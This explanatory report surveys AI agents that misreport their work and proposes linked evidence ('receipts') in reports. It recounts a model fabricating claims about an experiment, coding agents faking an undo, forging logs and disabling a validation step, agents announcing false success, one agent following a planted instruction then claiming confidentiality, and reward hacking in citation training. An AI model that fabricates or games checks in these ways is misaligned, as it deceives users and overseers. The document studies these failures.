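False claims are harder to notice when they come with good evidence for something else. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) includes an example from September 2026 involving a recent model. The audit mainly measures how well agents answer questions from a collection of financial documents.

Sánchez wrote the documents and 41 questions, each question designed to need two to five linked look-ups. One model from each of six companies answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full collection. Each answer had to include a confidence score and a list of the files that supported it. With the full collection, accuracy fell by between 4.1 percentage points (GPT-5.6-sol) and 17.8 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The models gave confidence scores of at least 80 out of 100 to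 120 of the 167 wrong answers that came with a score.

The marking software behind these figures had faults. It searched each answer for the expected text, so it rejected some correct answers written in another form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Two questions conflicted with their source documents. Without those two, the fall in accuracy is statistically clear for only two of the six models. A provisional re-marking reduced the share of wrong answers with high confidence from 72% to about half.

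Another faulty question shows how a weak test can arise by accident. Its answer key required a detail the question hadn't asked for. Models from three companies sometimes included the detail anyway and earned marks, while models from the other three scored zero. The software gave the same results each time it ran, so a signed log of its output would have preserved a difference in scores that the answer key had created.

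The September case happened while Sánchez was preparing the paper with help from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model and one of the six in the audit. Over several replies, the model presented accurate tables from the experiment's result files. It also made three claims about the experiment that it had no basis for:

- It gave a false account of what one of the project's scripts did.
- It described the paper as having no way to test questions that need many look-ups, although the 41 questions included some that needed five.
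- It ranked the objections a hostile reviewer might raise, based on a design for the group of models that it hadn't verified.

The model presented the false claims as confidently as the tables. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies in the model's account of the experiment, checked the source documents, and challenged it. The model then wrote that the tables were real and that it had fabricated the false claims.

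The whole reply could have passed a check against the result files because its numbers matched. Linking each claim to its own evidence would have separated the accurate claims from the false ones. The tables would link to the result files. The claim about the script would need a link to the script, where a reader could see the mismatch. The claim that something was missing would need a search of the whole project. Sánchez argues for such links and calls them "receipts", a term that here covers more than records of tool calls. The audit doesn't test whether requiring them would have prevented the false claims.

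This is also a single case, which Sánchez reported because it went wrong, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. The transcript isn't in the public data, though reviewers can ask for it. The case also doesn't establish why the model made the claims. It may never have opened the script, or it may have read it and later confused it with another. The saved session runs to more than 7,000 lines, which makes such confusion plausible, although Sánchez saw no sign that the length had degraded the model's work. The model wrote that it had invented the statements to sound complete, but it wrote this after Sánchez had challenged it, and the explanation had no more evidence behind it than the original claims.

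### Incidents in real use

For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected complaints about coding assistants from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems. They started with 16,586 reports about 13 systems. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. Four of the paper's 33 failure categories concern false or weakened evidence.

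| Category | What the agent did | Incidents | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Claimed an action or investigation with no evidence that it took place | 86 | 15.7% |
| Fabrication | Forged evidence, such as a terminal log | 53 | 9.7% |
| False assurance | Presented flawed or unverified work with great confidence | 50 | 9.1% |
| Evasive repair | Hid an error or a failing test without fixing the cause | 13 | 2.4% |

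An incident can belong to several categories. Al Hasan and Biswas say that words like "deception" describe what the agents produced, not what the models intended.

In one incident, a developer told an agent to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then claimed that it had undone the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences. The change was still there, as rerunning the comparison would have shown in seconds.

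Another agent rewrote part of a data-collection system against the user's instructions, and the new code crashed. The agent invented a history of changes to the project to explain the crash. The version-control system records the project's real history, which is independent evidence for checking that explanation.

Evasive repair, which removes an error without fixing its cause, produces weak tests. One agent disabled a validation step that had raised an error, so the error disappeared but the fault remained. Any later run without errors would have been genuine but almost useless as evidence that the fault was fixed. A reader would have to check what the agent changed as well as the result.

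These counts don't show how often agents mislead people, because they leave out every session that nobody complained about, including those where the user never noticed being misled. They also depend on how the researchers labelled each complaint. In a separate analysis of what the agents did, Al Hasan and Biswas count 60 instances of fabrication in bug-fixing alone, more than the 53 in the table.

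The causes are uncertain too, because most complaints don't include a trace. When the researchers closely examined 15 incidents, they attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it. Fifteen incidents are too few to estimate the proportions, but they suggest that a better model wouldn't prevent every case.

In Advani's study of false success, 616 of the 9,876 simulated customer-service runs (6.2%) ended with the agent falsely announcing success. GPT-5.2 did so in 13% of the tasks it failed, compared with 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's written reasoning in these cases was often long, but the model used it to argue that the action should have worked and didn't check whether it had.

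False success made up 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, compared with nearly half in the airline and retail tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer could also check the system's state. That may discourage false claims or correct them early, but the tasks differed in other ways, and telecom had only 15 cases. Advani treats the difference as a hypothesis to test.

On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated email, shopping and music apps, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whether or not they had done the task. A harness could sign and store that entry, but the entry would not show whether the task was done. With the other two designs, 75.8% of the failed runs that recorded a verdict recorded "success". Often the agent had read data several times and changed nothing. The models were old, including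 GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the rate is out of date, but any model could produce an uninformative status field.

EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports on a December 2026 study of 135 papers written by nine AI agents. The researchers found research-integrity defects in 114 of the papers, and only three agents produced a paper that passed the integrity review. The total doesn't separate invented results from other breaches of good practice, but it suggests that readers can't judge the work by the finished manuscript alone.

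### Error, habit, design or intent

A model may make a false claim because of an error (such as losing track of which tests ran), a habit (such as always ending with good news), or a harness that hides a failure. It may also represent the truth in some way and state something else in order to mislead. To tell these causes apart, someone has to change one thing at a time and see whether the false claims stop.

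| Possible cause | What to change | Relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Show the agent the correct record again before it writes the report | None of these studies isolates this |
| Habit of the model | Run different models in the same harness | Gurram's models differed widely |
| Harness design | Run the same model in a different harness | Qwen2.5-14B called tools far more often with native function calling |
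| Intent | Change what the agent gains from a false claim and keep the facts the same | Claude Opus 4.8 chose misleading summaries when told to maximise a score |

The last result, from Oikonomou and Raonic's experiment, shows that an incentive can change which evidence a model selects. It isn't clear evidence of a wish to deceive, because the model was following the researchers' instruction to maximise the score.

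Incidents from real use are harder to explain, since nobody can rerun the same session with one thing changed. A contradiction between the trace and the report doesn't prove that the agent lied. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) describes an agent that followed a planted instruction to post a filename publicly, then stated in its final answer that it had kept the filename confidential. The record of the post was available to the agent, but the model may have failed to use it, or may have written the assurance that usually ends such a task. Only six of the 512 main runs with harmful instructions ended in harm, and in two of those the agent's answer gave a false count while the verified count was correct.

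An agent's confession doesn't prove why it made a false claim either. The agent that invented a project history later wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." A model that has learned to agree with angry users might write the same sentence whatever had caused the original claim. A confession is a good reason to search the trace, but it needs supporting evidence like any other claim.

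The model's written reasoning could help if it shows the model planning to hide something, but OpenAI reports in its safety documents that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Fortune (2026), Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and its monitoring flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. That category is broader than false reporting, so the share of false work reports may have fallen by more than half or by less. If the monitoring relies on the model's reasoning, some of the fall could also come from problems that the monitoring no longer detects.

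Developers decide how much of this outsiders learn. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed further troubling behaviour by its models, including fabricated information (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). It was also preparing a voluntary framework for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover the incidents it had reported on.

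The engineer can reject a false claim without knowing its cause, but she needs to know the cause to prevent the next one. A clearer error message may be enough if the agent didn't recognise that a tool had failed, but it won't help if the agent recognised the failure and had something to gain by hiding it.

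## What happens when evidence is rewarded in training

Training often gives agents an incentive to hide failures, because developers reward some answers more than others. Rewarding good evidence may make agents' reports more honest, but no reward measures good evidence exactly, and a model gets better at whatever the reward does measure.

### Convincing evidence and true evidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring system gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. GRPO, the method used to train most of the agents in this section, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If attempts that end with "all tests pass" tend to score higher, the model will write that sentence more often, whether or not it understands the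 reward or aims for it.

Suppose a developer trains the shop's agent on thousands of bug fixes, and a language model scores how convincing the evidence in each report is. If the scorer reads only the report, invented test output scores as high as real output, and the agent doesn't have to spend four minutes running tests that might fail. If the scorer looks up every link in the harness's records, invented output earns nothing. Both methods encourage better evidence, but the first also encourages more convincing forgeries. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

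### TRACER

In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions about images and link every sentence to a tool result. The agent runs on an eight-billion-parameter model and has seven tools, including text recognition, a calculator and web search. In one example, a user asks when a manufacturer shown in a picture first entered motorcycle racing. The agent gets a description of the image to identify the manufacturer, then searches the web for the date.

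Each link has three parts:

- The tool turn identifies the call, such as the web search that the agent made third.
- The evidence span is the exact part of the result that the agent relies on.
- The relation is quotation if the sentence repeats the evidence, compression if it shortens it, and inference if it derives something from it.

A verifier checks that the call exists, that the span comes from its result, and that the span supports the sentence in the stated way. Every sentence needs at least one link. The reward is

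*reward = A × T × (1 + 0.5C)*.

*A* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it's wrong. *T* is 1 if every link passes and 0 if any link fails. *C* is the share of the agent's tool calls that at least one valid link cites.

| Answer | A | T | C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all links valid, all four calls cited | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Correct, all links valid, two of four calls cited | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
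| Correct, one bad link | 1 | 0 | Any | 0 |
| Wrong, all links valid | 0 | 1 | Any | 0 |

Training also gives a small bonus to the text of each tool request whose result ends up supporting a correct, fully traceable answer.

An all-or-nothing rule suits short answers, such as the reference answers in this dataset, which average 2.4 sentences, but it would work badly for long reports. If each link independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with three links passes 86% of the time, but a report with 40 links passes only 13% of the time. An agent trained under this rule would therefore score higher by writing less.

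Rewarding *C* could also backfire in a work report. A search for contrary evidence that finds none is useful, but the report might have no claim that cites it. An agent could also raise *C* by quoting each uncited result in a pointless sentence.

Yu and colleagues first trained the model on example answers with links (supervised training), then used reinforcement learning. They also repeated the reinforcement stage with one part of the reward removed each time. The table gives results on 2,550 test questions. Link F1 compares the agent's links with a set of reference links.

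| Version | Correct answers | Fully traceable answers | Link F1 | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 73.56% | 77.53% | 70.70% | 4,034 |
| Reinforcement, full reward | 78.23% | 93.61% | 90.52% | 3,486 |
| Reinforcement without *C* | 75.13% | 87.28% | 79.28% | 4,251 |
| Reinforcement without *T* | 74.58% | 91.67% | 82.77% | 3,839 |

The full reward improved traceability by 16 percentage points and accuracy by almost five points, and the agent made 14% fewer tool calls. At least on these tasks, the agent provided better evidence without losing accuracy.

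Surprisingly, traceability rose by 14 points in the last row even without the rule that every link must pass. This is probably because *C* counts only valid links, so the agent still had an incentive to produce them.

These results don't rule out that the agent learned to satisfy the judge. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided which test answers were traceable, using the same kinds of checks as the reward. Software could confirm that a call exists and contains the quoted text, but deciding whether an inference is reasonable takes judgement. An agent that had learned to word weak inferences persuasively could score well in both training and testing. The rise in link F1 is somewhat more independent evidence, although a language model also wrote the reference links. A stronger test would have people grade a sample of answers from before and after the reinforcement stage without knowing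 which were which.

### Rewarding citations in research agents

Many research agents learn from a simpler reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This doesn't seem to improve their citations. Khan and Bhuyan found no improvement in three such agents, and their comparison was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that rewarding only the outcome even led a medical agent to retrieve evidence, then ignore it and guess from memory. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that agents trained this way often reached correct answers through reasoning that wasn't faithful to the evidence. To address this, it adds a score for faithfulness to the reward.

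Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, reward citations directly. They use questions that require an agent to find several facts in sequence. A language model splits each question into the facts that a full solution must establish, about ten on average in one set of test questions. During training, a second model checks whether the agent's answer names the people or things involved, whether the cited pages support each fact, and whether the supported facts connect to the final answer. The reward is

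*reward = 0.7A + 0.3A × F*,

where *A* is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *F* is the agent's share of established facts, divided by the highest share in its group of attempts. A correct answer with half as many established facts as the best attempt earns 0.85, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of an agent with 30 billion parameters on questions that all three had solved.

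| Version | Pages cited | Facts with support | Facts with support that connect to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Reward for correct answers and citations | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The ordinary reward made the evidence slightly worse. The agent had learned to guess from the last few clues in a question without checking the others. The citation reward reversed this, but about half of the required facts still had no supported connection to the answer.

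Rewarding citations can encourage agents to exploit the reward. An agent could cite dozens of pages, hoping that some support its claims, so Zhang and colleagues count only the first 20 addresses. The check for connected facts prevents another exploit. If a question asks for a chemist who was born in a port and won a particular prize, an agent could cite one page about a chemist born in a port and another about a different chemist who won the prize. Both citations would be accurate, but together they wouldn't answer the question. When the researchers removed this check, a smaller agent learned to match the required facts to unrelated people or things, and its accuracy on one difficult benchmark fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

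*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes another research agent whose answers, during training, copied retrieved text word for word to get a high score for citation precision. As training continues, a language model compares several of the agent's answers and writes new scoring criteria, including penalties for shortcuts it detects. However, the system drops any criterion on which every answer gets the same score, because that criterion can't tell the answers apart. A penalty for copying might therefore disappear if all the answers copied equally, which is when it would be most needed.

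*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adapts DR Tulu's citation reward to penalise both missing and irrelevant citations. Both penalties are needed because an agent could avoid a penalty for irrelevant citations by citing nothing, and a penalty for missing ones by attaching a random page to every sentence. *ATTRICITE* (2026) prevents invented references more simply, by letting an agent cite only papers that it has retrieved and that a scholarly index lists. The agent can still choose the wrong paper.

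### How a reward for support teaches copying

The clearest demonstration of these shortcuts is by Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They trained models to write answers from supplied passages and rewarded the share of sentences that a checker judged the passages to support. Copied sentences nearly always pass such a check. Let *ρ* be the share of copied sentences, *c* the share of copied sentences that have support, and *a* the share of the model's own sentences that have support. The reward is then

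*reward = a + ρ(c − a)*.

Suppose *a* is 80% and *c* is 95%. An answer scores 0.80 on average with no copying, 0.875 if half of it is copied, and 0.95 if all of it is copied, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward, then tried two common defences, penalising it for drifting too far from the original model and for copying. They call a sentence empty if the checker accepts it based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

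| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

All three kinds of training raised the reward but made the answers less informative, so the reward alone was a misleading measure of success. The basic reward almost reached its maximum because the model had mostly stopped writing sentences of its own. Penalising copying led the model to refuse most questions.

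The proposed fix gives a sentence credit only if it is mostly in the model's own words, adds information beyond the question, and is supported by the passages. It also scores each sentence separately. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence the score of the whole answer, so a copied sentence in a good answer is rewarded because of the sentences around it. Among sentences whose probability GRPO would have changed in the researchers' samples, it would have raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied ones, close to the 75.5% for those the model had written itself and supported properly.

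Pham and colleagues tested four models on five sets of questions, using checkers that were not used in training. At the median, the new method reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by 38% and raised the number of supported ones by 46%. But when two language models compared whole answers, they rated the new answers about equal to the original models' answers.

An exact line from a test log is often the best evidence for a claim in a work report, but copying becomes a problem when quotations replace the claims the reader needs. The shop's agent could fill its report with genuine log lines and never mention that two servers were still running the old version. A list of required items would expose that omission, which a score for supported sentences would miss. About two-thirds of the links in TRACER's dataset are quotations, and Yu and colleagues don't report whether reinforcement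 learning increased that share.

### Does training teach models to fabricate?

There is less evidence on whether training also teaches models to invent material, as opposed to copying real text. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes the best-known earlier result, by Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on human ratings learned to mislead their raters, although nobody had trained them to do so. Wen and colleagues studied persuasive answers, not false records of work.

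*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a simulator that developers can use to train agents without running real software. Given an agent's command, the simulator predicts what the tool would return. A language model judge scored these predictions, and the simulator learned to add assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Yang and colleagues point out that these additions raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate.

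The simulator's developers made three changes:

- Programs that test whether a prediction is right now supply a tenth of the reward, and praise can't influence them.
- Where only one output is possible, the judge looks for an exact match, so added praise earns nothing.
- The judge sees only the predicted output, without the simulator's reasoning.

This case shows that training can produce false assurances inside text that looks like a tool result. The simulator was supposed to make up tool output, so it isn't an example of an agent passing off invented evidence as real. An agent trained in such a simulator might also learn that actions succeed when they would fail in a real system.

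Yang and colleagues mention another case of self-praise, in which an assistant trained with a method called SALMON began adding notes that called its own answers helpful or perfect, until the developers added a rule against this. Praise doesn't fool every judge, though. Yang and colleagues also cite tests by Zheng and colleagues in which persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

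Naboulsi tested for fabricated citations more directly, using 900 questions about law, medicine and other research. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had no correct source. The main analysis covered three base models, which had learned only to predict text, and three later training stages of each. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

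| Models | Ordinary question | Question that asks for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Models with further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking the further-trained models for a long answer without mentioning citations gave a rate of about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. Naboulsi later added a fourth base model, which behaved more like the further-trained models. Its raw rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the question asked for citations.

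The increase doesn't show that a reward caused the fabrication. Most of it appeared after supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. The next stage, which trains models on preferences between answers, raised the rate further, and the final stage made almost no difference. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most on questions with obscure but real sources, but it didn't. Models that follow instructions better may be more likely to supply citations when asked, including ones they don't know. One of the base models included a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, so it had far fewer chances to invent one.

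In a second test, Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, such as their number and whether they looked properly formatted. It scored the further-trained model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, nearly all the pairs had tied scores. A reward that counts citations without checking the sources would therefore favour models that fabricate more, but this doesn't show that developers used such a reward.

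Naboulsi's automatic checks were right about 72% of the time on a hand-labelled sample, after adjusting for how the sample was drawn, and they tended to mark real citations as fabricated. Naboulsi answers "possibly, but not proven" to the question of whether fake citations are reward hacking.

Naboulsi also describes a newer experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026) that did change the training. They trained a model with reinforcement learning in 80 environments they had identified as easy to cheat in. The model then misbehaved far outside those environments, yet appeared as aligned as the original in many standard tests. This is stronger evidence that rewards can cause misconduct, but it didn't concern citations.

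### The missing experiment

None of these studies directly tests whether rewarding evidence teaches an agent to fabricate provenance. A direct test would train several copies of one model on the same coding tasks and vary only how their reports are rewarded.

| Group | What earns a reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | Completing the task, as measured by hidden tests |
| 2 | The same, plus evidence that convinces a judge who reads only the report |
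| 3 | The same, plus evidence that a judge confirms in the harness's signed records |

All three groups would have to write reports with links, so that the format didn't cause a difference between them. Some tasks would be impossible and some tools would fail, because an agent that always succeeds has little reason to invent anything. The agent would also need an opportunity to fabricate evidence, such as a folder where it could save its own "test output". Afterwards, the researchers would compare every report with records that the agent could neither see nor change.

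The researchers should count invented records, misreported records, selected records and weak tests separately. If the second group invented records more often than the first, that would be good evidence that rewarding convincing evidence teaches fabrication. The third group might invent fewer records but select favourable ones more often, which would show that checking the records had shifted the problem from invention to selection without solving it.

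If the reports were independent, about 430 per group would usually be enough to distinguish a 5% fabrication rate from a 10% rate. Reports from the same trained model aren't independent, so each group would also need several separate training runs. A final test should use unfamiliar tasks and tell the agent that nobody will check its links, to see whether it still reports honestly.

### Scoring the report separately from the task

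TRACER and the citation reward of Zhang and colleagues both give no reward for a wrong answer. An agent that has failed gets zero whether it admits the failure or invents a success, so training gives it no incentive to report failures honestly. The incentive is worse if the scorer accepts a false claim of success. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator who gives credit for claimed success rewards the report instead of the work, and that training on such scores may reinforce false claims.

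When Zhang and colleagues simply added points for evidence to failed attempts, the smaller agent's accuracy on the difficult benchmark fell from 17.5% to 13.3%. In groups with few correct attempts, the added points put some wrong attempts above the average score, so training reinforced the wrong answers along with their citations.

A better design might score the agent's code and its report separately, and apply each score only to that part of the output. Hidden tests would score the code, and a comparison with the records would score the report. If the shop's agent failed to fix the bug, it would get zero for the code whatever it wrote in the report, but it could still earn full marks for an accurate report. Pham and colleagues already assign rewards to single sentences, so applying a score to only part of an output is technically possible.

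The report score shouldn't carry too much weight, though. With equal weights, an agent that did nothing and said so would earn half the available reward. The scorer would also need a list of required items, to rule out vague reports.

### Rewarding confessions

In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI propose having a model write a separate confession after its main answer. The confession would be "rewarded solely for honesty", and the model would keep whatever reward its main answer had earned, even if the confession revealed that it had cheated. They compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays people to turn themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds of their crime.

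Suppose the shop's agent deletes two failing tests and reports that all tests pass. If admitting this lost it the reward for the task, training would teach it to hide what it did. If it keeps that reward and earns more for an accurate confession, it does better by telling the truth. Barak and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about how models will behave.

The main report could still be false under this system, since the agent still earns a reward for it. The engineer would therefore need to receive the confession along with the report. The proposal also relies on a scorer that can tell whether a confession is true. A scorer that couldn't would recreate the original problem by rewarding confessions for being convincing.

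Models can also confess to things that aren't true. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gave several models hidden quirks and questioned them about their goals. A comparison model with no implanted quirk still "confessed" to specific, bad-sounding goals when questioned. Nobody had trained it with a reward for confessing, but such a reward could make false confessions more common. Training should reward accuracy, so that "I have nothing to confess" earns the full reward when it's true. An admission about work can also link to evidence, like any other claim. For example, "I deleted two tests" could link to a comparison of the files before and after.

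### Keeping some checks out of training

If a check contributes to the reward, a high score on it may mean only that the model has learned to pass it. Developers can get a more reliable measure from checks that training never uses. Pham and colleagues did this by judging the final answers with a language model from a different family and with a separate small checker. Three of their five question sets also played no part in training.

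A second checker isn't enough if it has the same weakness as the first. Two of the checkers that Pham and colleagues kept out of training also rejected copied sentences much less often than original ones, so either could have given the short, copied answers high scores. Simple measurements of copying, length and refusals revealed the problem. For the shop's agent, a developer could use the harness's records in the reward and keep a different kind of check out of training, such as rerunning the tests on a separate server or having a person read some of the reports.

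The judge used in the reward needs to be checked again after training. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with human verdicts on 164 required facts and found it was right 95.1% of the time. But the answers they used came from the agent before reinforcement learning, when it had not had a chance to learn what the judge would accept.

The reward could also use signals from inside the model. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal values of a model with eight billion parameters as it wrote citations. On new questions, the classifier separated real citations from fabricated ones with an AUROC of 0.886, where guessing scores 0.5. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than guessing, so developers would probably need labelled citations from each model they wanted to check. Adding such a classifier to the reward could teach the model to fabricate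 citations without producing the signal the classifier detects.

Developers can also make a check less reliable without including it in the reward. If they train ten versions of an agent and release the one that does best on the hidden tests, they are partly selecting for flaws those tests miss. They could avoid this by using one set of hidden tests to choose a version and a fresh set to decide whether to release it.

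## Whether linked evidence should be required

At least one large developer already trains its coding agent to link claims to evidence. The EU will soon require some AI systems to log events automatically, but it won't require agents to link what they report to those logs. Requiring links would therefore go beyond current law, and its benefits are worth comparing with those of a simpler rule, such as keeping a full log for a checker to search.

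### What coding agents provide today

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has cited its own logs since its release in May 2025. According to the *Codex system card*, OpenAI trained it to cite terminal logs and files as evidence of its actions. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) reproduces the instructions the model received at launch. If the agent browsed files or ran commands, it "must add citations to the final response" where relevant. Each citation gives line numbers in a file or in stored terminal output, and those lines must bear directly on the word or clause before the citation.

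In the shop's report, "all tests pass" would link to lines of test output. The agent's instructions are to prefer files unless terminal output is directly relevant, so "Fixed the bug" would probably link to the changed code, which is weak evidence that the fix works.

The instructions also deal with outdated test results. A team can store a file called AGENTS.md with its code, listing checks for the agent to run. Codex has to run all of them after its last edit, even if it changed only documentation, unless the user tells it to skip them.

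Codex puts its citations in its final response to the user, not in the pull request message, so a colleague who reviews the pull request later may see the claims without the evidence. AGENTS.md can set rules for pull request messages, so a team could use it to ask for test results in them.

The citations are mandatory only because the model is instructed to provide them. The phrase "where relevant" leaves much of the choice to the agent, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any software that rejects a report with missing or unsuitable links. Users don't have to open the links. OpenAI does call it "essential" for them to review and validate all of the code before use, but nothing enforces this advice.

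Other coding agents tend to supply evidence for a whole task. Google launched Antigravity in November 2025 with agents that produce plans, screenshots and browser recordings, and GitHub's Copilot coding agent keeps a session log that the user can open. A screenshot of the shop's payment page is useful, but the engineer still has to work out which sentence of the report it supports.

### What the law and draft standards cover

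Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs have to capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system once it is in use.

The article comes closest to requiring linked evidence in its rules for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. These systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator could use these logs to trace a match to its evidence. For other high-risk systems, the article lists the purposes of logging but doesn't specify which fields the logs must include.

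The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market before these dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that repairs an online shop's code would probably not count as high-risk.

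Even for high-risk systems, the usual log of inputs, outputs and tool calls may not be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a machine-learning conference paper, argues that when people and AI systems share work, many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which such a log can miss.

Most other relevant documents are drafts. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, and a submission doesn't imply the IETF's approval. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) and *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) are two such drafts. An IETF working group has adopted a third, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS).

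| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic logs for high-risk systems |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Initial public draft, July 2026 | Documentation of datasets and models, but not of whole systems |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Initial public draft, August 2026 | Ways to evaluate AI systems |
| AIMS | IETF working-group draft, September 2026 | Agents' identities, permissions and audit records |
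| Farley | Independent draft, expires 2 March 2027 | Signed records of decisions to allow or refuse a tool call |
| Birkholz and colleagues | Individual draft, first version expired 29 August 2026 | A common format for signed records of agents' sessions |

AIMS states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". Zhao explains that "must" in an IETF draft applies only to people who implement the draft and creates no legal duty. He also found that none of the current drafts he examined specifies which records would settle a particular claim. Birkholz and colleagues compared eleven existing sets of rules, covering areas such as payment cards, banking and government cloud services. They identified eleven common requirements, which include timestamps, protection against tampering, and records of who did what, but not evidence for an agent's own statements.

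NIST plans security controls for single agents and teams of agents, and one of its centres has published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed evidence collection as future work ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI). The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises filings in which several organisations told NIST that logging standards are still immature.

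### What a requirement would add

Requiring links would make some false claims easy to detect. If the shop's agent never ran the tests, it has no test run to link to, and software can detect the missing link without understanding the report. The engineer can treat an unlinked claim as unsupported only if links are compulsory, because an agent may leave out an optional link just to be brief.

Most of the false claims in Yang and colleagues' study overstated the agent's success, and the agent had often done real work that it could have linked to. One agent pushed its changes to the wrong branch. A link to the push would have made the mistake easier to find, because the output includes the branch name, but somebody would still have had to compare that name with the right one.

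Supporters can also argue that links draw readers' attention to the evidence, but this is less convincing because people seldom open citations and the agent decides where the links lead. Codex favors file citations, so a reader may look at the changed code more often than at evidence that the code works. A stricter rule could require the agent to quote the decisive line of evidence next to each claim.

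A stronger argument is that links leave a record for later disputes. Suppose the shop's agent reports in January that it has fixed the double charges, and in March a customer's bank asks about a double charge from February. The engineer can follow the link to the evidence the agent cited in January, without guessing which of several hundred log entries it relied on. The engineer can then find out whether the agent misread good evidence or a reviewer accepted poor evidence.

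Linked evidence can be checked only while the records still exist. Birkholz and colleagues list minimum retention periods of six months under the AI Act and 12 months under the payment-card industry's standard, which also requires the last three months to be immediately available. US government cloud services have to keep logs for 12 months, then for another 18 in cheaper storage. If the shop deleted its test output after 30 days, the link from January would be useless by March.

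The company that keeps the records might also remove the embarrassing ones. Farley explains that removing a receipt from the middle of a signed chain breaks the chain, but removing the latest ones leaves every remaining signature and hash valid. The latest receipt is usually the one an operator would most like to hide. To detect the deletion, a reviewer needs a signed statement of how many receipts there were and what the last one contained, stored where the operator can't change it. Even then, an operator could show two reviewers different histories, each internally consistent, so the reviewers would also have to compare what they received.

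### Objections and replies

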